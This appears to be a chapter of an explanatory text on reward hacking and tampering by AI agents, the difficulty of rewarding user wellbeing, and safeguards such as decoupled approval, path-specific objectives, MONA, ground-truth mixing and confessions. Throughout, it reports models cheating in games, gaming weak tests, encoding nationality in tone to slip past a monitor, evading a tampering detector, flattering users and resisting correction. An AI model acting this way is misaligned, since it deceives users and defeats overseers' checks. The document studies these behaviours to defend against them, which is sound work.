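A single agent can also get into the habit of using an exploit. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in text-based games so that a program could detect every use. In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games and the solution hidden in a file. Some models took several games to discover the file, but once a model had used it, it was almost certain to do so again.

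Some of the repeated cheating that Roth and colleagues call addictive may come from what the model knows, not from a lasting change in its willingness to cheat. A model that remembers where the answers are can cheat again with almost no effort. The test also involved only three models, with 20 runs each, and two others never cheated in this set-up.

Across most models and games, cheating became more common as the puzzles got harder, which is consistent with the delusion-box threshold. Telling models to follow the rules reduced cheating, and explicitly forbidding hacks reduced it further, but some models still cheated. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning had little effect, though Claude and Gemini cheated slightly less.

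Models also differ widely in how often they cheat. Roth and colleagues tested twelve models on 21 games, in runs of three games each, and counted the runs that included at least one cheat. Averaged over four kinds of exploit, the rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 9.5% and won 58.3% of the games in which it didn't cheat, the highest share of any model tested. Capable models therefore don't have to cheat often, though a low rate in these games doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

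### A case where cheating declined

Selecting agents by a numerical grade doesn't always make them cheat more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote the code around an unchanged language model, including its instructions, memory and search strategy. Over eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven that raised its grade on research tasks.

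The researchers then measured cheating on a kind of task not used in the selection. Agents had to speed up small pieces of GPU code and saw only how fast each piece ran in isolation. The researchers put the same code into real training programs to see how much of the speedup remained. The original agent cheated on 55% of 38 test cases, an intermediate version on 39% and the final version on 32%. An agent that human engineers had developed over two years also cheated on 39%.

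The fall from 55% to 32% amounts to about nine cases, and Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites caused it. One possible cause is an instruction in the final version, which reminded the model that hidden data would determine its score and that it should prefer robust solutions. The selection method may also have helped. Agents worked towards a visible score, but the system kept or discarded them according to a separate grade on data they never saw, so a trick that raised only the visible score gave an agent no advantage. The result is therefore compatible with the theory of tampering, which concerns agents that can influence the score that counts.

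The final agent did change one evaluation. A scoring script failed every test case whenever one crashed, and the agent patched it to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues reasonably call the patch a repair. The agent in the grid world also changes how its work is scored, but in a way its designers did not want. A monitor that checked only for changes to the scorer would flag both.

### From coding graders to judged helpfulness

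Of these experiments, only the one by Denison and colleagues started with the kind of approval users give an assistant. The July incident and the studies by Hu, Roth and Srikanth and their colleagues involved programs that checked code, answers or moves in a game. The 2025 Anthropic study also used coding tasks for training, but the misbehaviour it found extended well beyond them.

The arguments about delusion boxes and reward functions apply to any score an agent can influence, so the incentive carries over. The tendency to act on it may carry over too. Qi and colleagues' model gave advice on building biological weapons when it predicted that this would satisfy a grader, so it tried to please graders outside coding tasks too. Encouragingly, OpenAI's training for beneficial traits improved results on tests of both sycophancy and reward hacking.

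Figures from coding tests are weak evidence about how often an assistant would tamper with a judgement of its helpfulness. Even within Roth and colleagues' games, how often a model used one exploit was a poor predictor of how often it used another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the hidden solution in 1.8% of runs but exploited a bug in the game's code in 36%.

Coding agents and assistants also have different means of tampering. A coding agent often runs its program in the same place as the tests, whereas an ordinary chatbot cannot reach the server that stores a user's thumbs-up. The chatbot can more easily change the evidence that the judge sees. For example, an assistant with access to a user's calendar could add a flight it had failed to book, and a judge that checked the calendar would accept the booking as real. Assistants are therefore more likely to tamper by creating false records than by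 editing reward code, which makes their tampering similar to lying in the conversation.

It would also be harder to count. Hu and colleagues could run suspicious code through a stricter test, and Roth and colleagues knew where they had planted each exploit, but researchers have no such check for most requests for help.

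## Why user wellbeing is hard to measure and to reward

If designers could reliably measure how much a conversation had helped someone, they could train agents on that measure directly, and an agent would get no reward for flattering a user or faking a booking. The natural candidate is the user's wellbeing, meaning how well their life goes for them over time. To use it, designers would have to define wellbeing, measure it in ordinary users, wait for it to change, and work out which replies changed it.

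### What makes a life go better

Suppose a student asks an assistant for an essay that is due tomorrow. The assistant can write the essay or help her write her own. Philosophers have several accounts of wellbeing, and which reply is better for her depends on the account.

If wellbeing is pleasure and the absence of pain, the finished essay is better for her tonight, though perhaps not over her whole degree. If it is satisfying desires, the answer depends on which desire counts, since she wants the essay done and also wants to write well. The assistant may also have shaped those desires, as the conspiracy theories shaped Bob's. If wellbeing is satisfaction with life as a whole, one essay probably makes no difference. If it is flourishing, which Aristotelians understand as living virtuously and developing one's abilities, she does better to write the essay herself, even if she resents the assistant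 for it.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, avoid choosing between these accounts by defining wellbeing loosely, in terms of a person's longer-term functioning and how their life turns out. They point out that an athlete in pain may be proud and happy, and that a smoker may enjoy a cigarette but despise the habit. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, divide wellbeing into thinking skills, relationships, emotional life, and a sense of identity and agency. These broad definitions avoid the philosophical dispute, but a reward has to be a single number, so somebody must still decide how to weigh the parts against each other, such as a gain in skill against added loneliness.

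The choice of wellbeing measure can reverse the verdict on an assistant. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. After adjustment for time spent chatting, people given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent on the chatbot. A reward for reducing loneliness would therefore discourage the personal conversations that a reward for reducing dependence would encourage.

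### What questionnaires and momentary reports miss

Psychologists have measured wellbeing for decades, mostly by asking people about it. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with each of five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life". The PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Anderson and colleagues recommend both for studies of AI assistants.

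These instruments suit comparisons between groups over months. They are imprecise for judging a single conversation, because good advice about a rental contract may save someone a lot of money without changing how they rate their life. People also get used to their circumstances, so their answers may drift back to where they started even though the improvement in their lives has lasted.

Another method is to ask people on their phones, several times a day, how they feel at that moment. This relies less on memory and picks up brief changes. But it records how people feel without recording what those feelings mean to them, so the athlete's training would count as a series of bad moments. The questions are also a nuisance, and people may ignore them on their worst days.

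It also matters when wellbeing is measured. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Personal advice temporarily lowered people's wellbeing, but two to three weeks later they were doing no better or worse than the hobby group. If designers rewarded an assistant for how people felt straight after a chat, training could teach it to steer them from their problems towards their hobbies.

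### Delay and the missing comparison

Some effects take far longer than three weeks to appear. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made them more productive at first, but their expertise gradually eroded. A developer that waited a year for such results would probably have already replaced the model it meant to correct.

Harm can also build up from replies that are individually harmless. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply on any one evening. After weeks of such replies, the user may have put off looking honestly at the relationship, yet no single rating would have penalised the assistant.

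Even a change measured at the right time needs a comparison group. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a mental health app over an academic semester. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among people with the app. In a study of app users alone, the whole fall would have looked like an effect of the app. The OpenAI and MIT trial had no group without a chatbot. Its participants became slightly less lonely and spent less time with other people, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

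A control group reveals the average effect of a system. Rewarding a particular reply would require something harder to know, which is how this user would have fared after a different reply. If *W*(A) is the user's later wellbeing after reply A and *W*(B) is their wellbeing after reply B, the benefit of A is

*W*(A) − *W*(B),

and only one of the two ever happens. Suppose an assistant encourages someone to leave a failing company, and their wellbeing falls from 6 to 5 over the next few months. Had they stayed, it would have fallen to 3. The advice was worth 2 points, but a reward based on the observed change would be −1.

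### Tracing an outcome to one reply

Researchers deal with the missing comparison by averaging over many people, and they need many more people to detect smaller effects. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) planned for 380 people in each of three groups in *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial of relationship advice, to have at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. If the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary, were 6 points on some scale, that difference would be 1.8 points.

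With *n* people in each group, the typical random error in the difference between two averages is σ√(2/*n*). To detect an effect a tenth as large, researchers need a tenth of the error and so a hundred times as many people. For an effect of *d* standard deviations, a simple test with 90% power and the usual 5% threshold needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / *d*² ≈ 21/*d*²

people per group, or about 234 when *d* is 0.30. Akbulut and colleagues needed more because they adjusted their threshold to allow for testing several outcomes. Their figure of 380 corresponds to roughly 34/*d*², which gives:

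| Effect, in standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 380 |
| 0.10 | 3,420 |
| 0.03 | 38,000 |
| 0.001 | 34 million |

The last row shows roughly what it would take to evaluate one reply. Suppose a month with an assistant raises someone's wellbeing by 0.30 standard deviations, and the assistant writes ten replies a day. If all 300 replies contributed equally, each would add 0.001 standard deviations. In practice the contributions would be very unequal, and a few replies might matter a great deal, but nobody would know in advance which ones.

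Instead of establishing the value of each reply separately, a developer could give all 300 replies the same reward, based on the user's wellbeing at the end of the month, and rely on a huge number of users to average out the noise. In principle this works, since unrelated errors partly cancel in a large batch. But a reply that improves wellbeing by 0.001 standard deviations explains less than a millionth of the variation between users. Illness, work, family and the other 299 replies account for the rest, and some of these influences are not random. People in distress ask different questions from people who are doing well, so the assistant's most careful replies would often be followed by poor outcomes.

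Comparing whole versions of an assistant is more realistic. To detect a difference of 0.03 between two versions, a developer would need answers from about 76,000 people. Akbulut and colleagues paid each person who completed their study about $56, and at that rate the survey would cost roughly $4.3 million. A company with hundreds of millions of users could survey them without paying, and if 5% replied, it would need to invite about 1.5 million. That is feasible, but it would show only which version was better on average among people who answer surveys. It would not identify the replies that training should reinforce.

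Following users for months also means linking their most private conversations to information about their health, relationships and work. Anderson and colleagues accept that such measurement is difficult and could encourage surveillance, but they reply that companies already train and design for engagement and retention, which may shape people's lives without anyone checking the results. They propose collecting as little information as possible from people who have agreed to it. This protects privacy but leaves a smaller and less typical sample, which makes the statistical problem worse.

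### Evidence that approval and benefit diverge

The difficulty of measuring wellbeing would matter little if users' approval closely tracked their benefit, because ratings are cheap to collect and arrive immediately. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest experimental evidence that approval and benefit can diverge. In one experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model over eight turns. The researchers set the model to be either sycophantic or not, and the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did.

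People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the other participants did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Two further experiments used imagined conflicts in which an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong. In these experiments, sycophantic replies made people feel 62% and 43% more in the right, and 28% and 21% less willing to make amends, respectively. Telling people whether the reply came from an AI or a human did not significantly change these effects.

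In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that the same participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Training on those ratings would favour the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence about cause, but the outcomes don't measure wellbeing closely. The researchers measured intentions within minutes of the conversation, not whether anyone later apologised, and "dependence" here mostly means wanting to use the model again. Some participants may have been right about their own conflicts. Since the experiments compared two kinds of reply, part of the difference may come from the more critical model making people doubt themselves.

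Potentially harmful conversations with Claude also received above-average ratings. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, and looked separately at those in which the harm seemed to have already happened. The thumbs-up rate was still above average when the transcript suggested that a user had adopted a false belief, but well below average when it suggested that a user had acted against their own values. Their explanation is that users who had acted against their values often expressed regret, while people who have come to believe something false seldom know it. If so, ratings penalise harms that users notice but reward some that they don't.

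This evidence is observational. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that users may want to defer to an assistant.

They then tested whether a reward model would correct the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, selected because they were especially likely to elicit disempowering replies, such as a moral verdict on someone the user knows. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies then picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger samples. The share of disempowering replies did not change substantially as the samples grew, so the reward model sometimes picked one when a better reply was available. It was less biased than the raw thumbs-up data, but it did not reliably select against disempowering replies.

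### Trials of advice and companionship

Acting on advice is a stronger sign of trust than a thumbs-up, but neither proves that the user benefited. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of people who discussed a personal problem said weeks later that they had followed the model's advice, as did 59.5% of those who talked about hobbies, whose conversations contained fewer suggestions. More than 60% of people followed even the advice that a model had classed as high-stakes. Yet the people who discussed a personal problem were no better off in the end than those who talked about hobbies.

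This null result concerns a single conversation. The hobby group also talked to a chatbot, so both kinds of conversation may have helped equally. The study did find that users whose model had personal information about them were more likely to follow its advice (77.7% against 73.6%) and reported higher wellbeing than users whose model lacked it. Sharma and colleagues mention another randomised trial from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues, which studied sustained use and also found no discernible long-term benefit.

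Akbulut and colleagues followed people through five days of relationship advice from an ordinary model, a model with memory of earlier sessions, or a model given a profile based on a survey. In all three groups, people came to find the model more competent and useful and felt closer to it. Personalisation had no detectable effect on closeness, on people's confidence in their own abilities or on how many impossible suggestions they accepted. People who used the ordinary model or the one with memory became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while those whose model had a profile did not.

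Approval therefore grew alongside a possible harm outside the chat, at least in two of the groups. Everyone in the trial used AI, so the change could also have come from answering the same questions twice. The null results are uncertain too, because Akbulut and colleagues designed the trial to detect effects of 0.30 standard deviations and analysed 992 people instead of the planned 1,140. The trial could easily have missed smaller effects of personalisation.

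The least favourable findings concern heavy use. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower wellbeing, in small part because companion users spent less time with people in person. For intensity of use, the estimate was −0.02 through time with people and −0.11 directly. In both studies people chose how much to use the chatbot, so low wellbeing may have led to heavy use as well as the reverse.

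Other results are encouraging. By the sixth week of the semester-long trial, people with the mental health app reported 0.33 standard deviations more positive emotion than the control group, and their resilience had grown. Their negative emotions did not change. They used the app about three and a half days a week, although only two were required. This is evidence that a conversational product can help people and be popular with them, but it is weak evidence about general-purpose assistants, because the app was built to improve mental health.

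In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked teachers, coaches, counsellors and others with experience of giving advice to judge replies to people struggling with self-discipline. The judges, who didn't know the sources, ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular replies on Reddit. The gap widened when they considered long-term benefit, but these were outsiders' predictions, and nobody followed the people who had asked for help. The judges also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better.

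Approval and benefit don't always conflict, since a warm, clear reply can be both popular and useful. But a reply that only pleases the user can get the same high rating, which makes it hard to use ratings to train for benefit.

### When a wellbeing score becomes the reward

Even if a developer overcame the practical obstacles and trained an assistant on users' answers to a monthly wellbeing questionnaire, Goodhart's law would apply to those answers as it does to any rating. A user who gives up hope of a better job may report more satisfaction with life, so training could favour replies that lower people's ambitions. It could also favour cheering users up just before the questionnaire arrives.

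The average wellbeing score can rise without any change in users' lives or opinions if unhappy users stop answering. If 60 users would rate their lives at 8 out of 10 and 40 would rate theirs at 4, the average is 6.4. If something in the assistant's manner leads half of the unhappy users to skip the questionnaire, the average among those who answer rises to 7, and training would reinforce that manner.

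Recommender systems offer a precedent. Denton and colleagues describe how platforms moved from rewarding clicks to rewarding "long-term value", but mostly measured that value by whether users remained active. People also stay with products they find addictive, so a longer time horizon did not by itself bring the reward closer to wellbeing.

A developer could avoid questionnaires by having a model estimate wellbeing from the conversation, but the estimate would then have the blind spots of a model judge. Sharma and colleagues found that their own grader sometimes judged replies with identical advice differently because one of them added a phrase such as "but you know best". A policy trained against that grader could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

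Estimates are safer when they supplement a measured outcome instead of replacing it. Anderson and colleagues suggest training a model to predict, from an unfinished conversation, how things will eventually turn out for the user. One way to use such predictions is potential-based shaping, which adds to each reply's reward the change

Φ(after the reply) − Φ(before the reply),

where Φ is the predicted outcome. Say the prediction starts at 5, rises to 7 after a flattering reply and falls to 6 after the next one. When the real outcome arrives, it takes over from the prediction, and Φ is zero. The additions are then +2, −1 and −6. They total −5, which is minus the starting prediction, and no reply can change that. The flattering reply gains 2 points at first but later steps take them back, so errors in the predictions may slow learning without changing which policy is best.

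This protection depends on someone eventually measuring the outcome. If the developer drops the follow-up to save money and rewards the prediction itself, any reward the flattering reply gained is never taken back. Even with a follow-up, as Anderson and colleagues note, shaping helps to assign credit but does not ensure that the final measure is the right one.

### The objection from paternalism

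Some people would object to rewarding an assistant for improving users' wellbeing even if wellbeing could be measured. An assistant that withholds an essay an adult has asked for, for her own good, treats her like a child. Rewarding wellbeing would also apply a company's idea of a good life to people who never agreed to it, even though standards of wellbeing differ between people and cultures, as Denton and colleagues point out. Sharma and colleagues think people must discover their values for themselves. On that view, an assistant that substitutes its own judgement for a user's may disempower the user even if its advice is good.

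Anderson and colleagues reply that users should choose whether an assistant challenges them, see a brief reason when it does, and be able to overrule it. They propose an opt-in wellbeing mode that leaves the ordinary assistant unchanged. They concede that some paternalism remains, since defaults and labels also steer people.

Training on approval also involves a value judgement, because it gives full weight to what the user thinks at the end of a reply and none to what the same person will think next month. This doesn't show that any particular measure of wellbeing would be better.

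Much of the disagreement also disappears when the assistant applies the user's own standard. A smoker who hates the habit may want an assistant that refuses to make excuses for it, and helping people keep their own resolutions is hardly paternalistic. The hard case is someone who, after thinking about it, still prefers to be flattered, and such people may be common. When Kumar and colleagues surveyed 148 undergraduates, many preferred discussing a personal problem with a friend-like chatbot or an ordinary commercial one to discussing it with a coach. An optional mode that avoids flattery could therefore miss many of the people flattery harms most, while a compulsory one would invite the original objection of paternalism.

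The objection is weakest when someone other than the user is harmed. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people less willing to apologise, and the person owed the apology had never used the assistant. The user's consent doesn't settle whether that person has been treated fairly, and a score for the user's wellbeing would also leave that person out.

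## Safeguards that separate the agent from its evaluation

Wellbeing is hard to reward directly, so developers will probably keep training assistants on imperfect judgements. Several safeguards can work with an imperfect judge and are meant to stop the agent from raising its score by changing the judge, the scoring rule or the evidence. Researchers have mostly tested them in simulated worlds, on mathematics or on code, rather than in conversations with real users.

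### Decoupled approval

When an agent receives a rating for the action it has just taken, an action that corrupts the rating also collects the corrupted score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, broke this link by sampling two actions at each step:

1. The policy picks an action, and the agent carries it out.
2. The policy independently picks a second action, called the query, which the agent does not carry out.
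3. A supervisor rates the query, taking its long-term consequences into account.
4. The update makes the query more or less likely, depending on the rating.

Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates at 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates at 0. Tampering also adds 10 points to whatever rating arrives next. If the policy tampers one time in ten, the average ratings are:

| What the supervisor rates | Average rating for working | Average rating for tampering |
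|---|---|---|
| The action taken | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| A separately sampled query | 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 |

With a separate query, both actions get the same average bonus, because the choice of query doesn't depend on whether the agent tampered. Working therefore still earns one point more on average than tampering, however large the bonus is.

Single updates can still go wrong. In 1% of steps, the agent tampers and the query is also tampering, so the bonus reinforces tampering. In another 9%, the agent tampers but the query is working, so the bonus reinforces working. For this policy, an update on tampering, the rarer action, shifts the odds nine times as much as an update on working, so the two effects cancel on average. Uesato and colleagues prove that, in general, the average update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted ratings.

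The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every query. Some such assumption is necessary, since an agent that replaced every rating with a constant would leave nothing to learn from. But the researchers acknowledge that theirs is too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the ratings of queries about those same actions. For example, flattery might persuade a user that flattering replies are good.

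If the 10-point bonus in the example applied only to queries about tampering, working would average 1 point and tampering would average 10*p*, where *p* is how often the policy tampers. Training would therefore favour working when *p* was below 10% and tampering when it was above. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the method may hold up as long as self-aggrandising actions are rare.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored each agent's feedback, so an agent could change its feedback by pushing the blocks.

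| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with rewards out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. That agent's 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. However, most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval of single steps, before any decoupling. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so these tests provide little evidence of how the method works with a fallible human supervisor.

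The detector caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The main advantage of decoupled approval over a penalty is that it doesn't depend on anyone recognising tampering.

However, the supervisor has to judge an action the agent never took. A chatbot's user would read one reply and rate another, without seeing how the second would have turned out. If the unsent reply falsely said that a flight was booked, the user might still believe it and rate it highly. Decoupling prevents the agent's actions from influencing the rating, but it does not correct a supervisor who is mistaken about the action being rated.

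### Judging plans by the present reward function

Some agents plan by predicting the results of several courses of action and choosing the one with the highest predicted reward. Such an agent can score every prediction with the reward function it has now, even when the plan would change that function. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. At step *k*, the agent stops maximising the sum of

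*R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ)

over future steps *t*, and maximises the sum of

*R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ)

instead. Here *S*ₜ is the state of the world at step *t*, and Θ stands for the settings of the reward function.

In a grid world with two rocks and one diamond, the settings wrongly reward rocks and penalise diamonds. An ordinary agent does best by changing both settings to +1 and delivering everything. An agent that judges plans by the present settings has no reason to change them, because that plan scores only 2 − 1 = 1 point per step, while delivering just the rocks scores 2.

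The agent may still resist correction. If it visits the user, the user will fix the settings, and the agent will later deliver the diamond, which is worth −1 by its current standards. An agent that foresees this avoids the user and keeps delivering rocks.

Everitt and colleagues describe another version, which plans as if its present reward function would govern all its future actions. It expects that visiting the user will change nothing, so it has no reason to avoid a visit. In their example, the user corrects this agent's settings, and it gathers diamonds as intended. It has no reason to seek correction either, so the user has to be able to reach it. Which version designers should choose depends on whether they care more about protecting the reward function from accidents or about being able to change it.

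Both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own choices. If other people or machines could read the function, an agent might alter the function to convince them that it would cooperate. Both also assume that the reward depends on the state of the world, not on the settings themselves.

An agent could instead treat the user's corrections as evidence of what the user wants. In the grid world, such an agent visits the user as soon as possible, provided it knows the corrections are trustworthy. But an agent that values information may seek it too aggressively, for instance by forcefully interrogating someone about their preferences. It may also ignore a valid correction if its designers gave it a poor model of how users behave.

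The arguments for all these designs are theoretical and apply most directly to agents that plan with an explicit reward function. Developers usually train language models on scores for text the models have already written. Protecting the reward function doesn't protect its inputs, such as a user's calendar, and Everitt and colleagues propose separate remedies for tampering with those inputs.

### Ignoring rewards gained by changing the user

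A similar calculation can remove the reward for changing a person. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if designers cannot easily specify what it should be like and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their objective counts an action's effects on the reward, except those that pass through the delicate part.

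To score an action *a*, the designers choose a default action and estimate how the delicate part, *Z*, would develop after it. They then calculate

reward(*a*, *Z* after the default action).

A system can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories, but the calculation uses the preferences he would have had if the system had left him alone. Every conspiracy theory then scores −100, so the system gains nothing by converting him. For the same reason, it gets no credit for changes people would later welcome, such as Diana coming to want exercise.

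The agent can still respond to changes it did not seek. In a toy example, a bystander blocks the short path to an ice cream. An agent can take the long path for 1 point, or push the bystander into a river and take the short path for 10. The path-specific agent takes the long path, because its calculation assumes the bystander is still blocking the short one. If the bystander falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

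Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Three versions of the method slowed this drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate recommendations caused more because they showed users the same topics repeatedly.

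The method therefore makes an agent safe only if its unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, a condition the researchers call stability. They suggest political preferences may be fairly stable because people already withstand pressure from many sides. Stability seems less likely in a long private conversation with an assistant, where one source may supply most of the arguments.

The objective is also hard to measure over several steps, because it combines the consequences of one action with how the person would have developed after a different one, and no experiment can observe both. Designers therefore need a simulation of the user or strong assumptions. Decoupled approval is a special case of the method. It treats the rating process as the delicate part and uses a second sample from the same policy as the default action.

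### Short horizons with approval of plans

Another way to discourage an agent from preparing later rewards is to stop crediting its actions with those rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combined this with an overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes an action to maximise

reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …,

where γ is the discount factor. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, uses

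reward now + approval now.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without observing its results. An agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see the value of each step.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. Ordinary training led the model to write correct but very simple tests that its code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better, hidden tests. MONA produced a lower measured reward and better code.

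In the second task, the model rewrote invented loan applications without the applicants' nationalities, then decided each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

With ordinary training, the model avoided mentioning nationality but encoded it in the tone of the text. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the difference to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality, and the same change had no effect on it.

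In the third task, a simple agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. When training credited actions with rewards that came far enough in the future, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. When trained with MONA, it pushed in only one box, as intended.

These results show that MONA can prevent hacks that nobody has detected, but agents trained with it will normally earn less total reward, because the method does not maximise that total. Some of the lost reward may come from good actions. In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that looked like a blunder to top players, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they considered monitoring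 sufficient.

The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on decisions that a frozen model made from the rewritten text. The policy learned to convey nationality to that model through tone, and the hack returned. Overseers can therefore lose much of the benefit by checking how a plan turns out, even though this is the obvious way to find out whether advice helped.

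MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised the test cases and printed the expected answers. The researchers say the method also cannot solve sycophancy, since a flattering reply earns approval immediately. A false claim that a flight is booked also earns immediate approval. MONA is better suited to preventing slower manipulation, such as encouraging a user to depend on the assistant so that they give higher ratings later.

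### Mixing in ground truth

A small amount of ground truth can keep a judge useful for longer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, on school mathematics problems. The model judged each of its own solutions by answering the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

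Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training on correct answers. When the researchers continued training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Solutions became formulaic, with repeated final answers and empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse in accuracy.

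Giving the judge the true answers to 10% of the training problems kept accuracy stable. With 1%, accuracy fell only slightly.

Surprisingly few true answers were needed. When a tenth of inflated self-grades are corrected, honest grading earns more reward than inflation only if the penalty is heavy. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The logarithm may also help because it automatically imposes a heavy penalty.

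Suppose a judge that cannot see the truth gives a correct answer a 95% chance of being right, and a wrong answer with a stock phrase 99%. If the judge can see the truth, it still gives the correct answer 95% but gives the wrong one only 0.1%. When the judge sees the truth on 1% of problems, the wrong answer's average advantage on the other 99% is

0.99 × log(0.99/0.95) ≈ 0.041.

Its average loss on the checked problems is larger:

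0.01 × log(0.95/0.001) ≈ 0.069.

The correct answer therefore gets a higher reward. If the reward were the probability itself, the stock phrase would gain about 0.04 and lose only about 0.01, so using it would still increase the reward. These probabilities are invented, and the researchers did not run this comparison.

The true answers appeared only in the judge's instructions, so the policy could not see which problems had them. A developer could copy this by checking a random 1% of flight bookings against the airline's records and giving the result to the judge. The effect on advice is less clear, since there may be no record to check. Honest behaviour on bookings might carry over to advice, but an experiment on mathematics problems with definite answers cannot show that it would.

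### Confessions with a separate reward

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) introduced a different approach, called confessions, which leaves the main reward unchanged. After its main answer, the model writes a second output reporting any misbehaviour, and this output earns reward only for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes follow-up results and some of the method's limitations. It compares a confession to a report on an anonymous tip line (quoted in Willison, 2026), because a model that cheated can earn a reward for admitting it and still keep the reward for cheating.

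In the flight-booking example, a false claim earns 0.9 on average and an honest attempt earns 0.6. If an honest confession adds one point to each, the false claim still scores higher, at 1.9 to 1.6. The method therefore makes the lie easier to find but no less rewarding. If developers deducted points for every lie the model confessed, they would give it a reason to hide its lies again.

A judge also has to score the confession. Barak and colleagues expect the honesty reward to be harder to hack than an ordinary task reward. This seems reasonable when a confession describes a specific violation, because the judge can look for evidence of it. When a confession reports no violations, the judge may have to check the whole task, which is as hard as judging the original answer.

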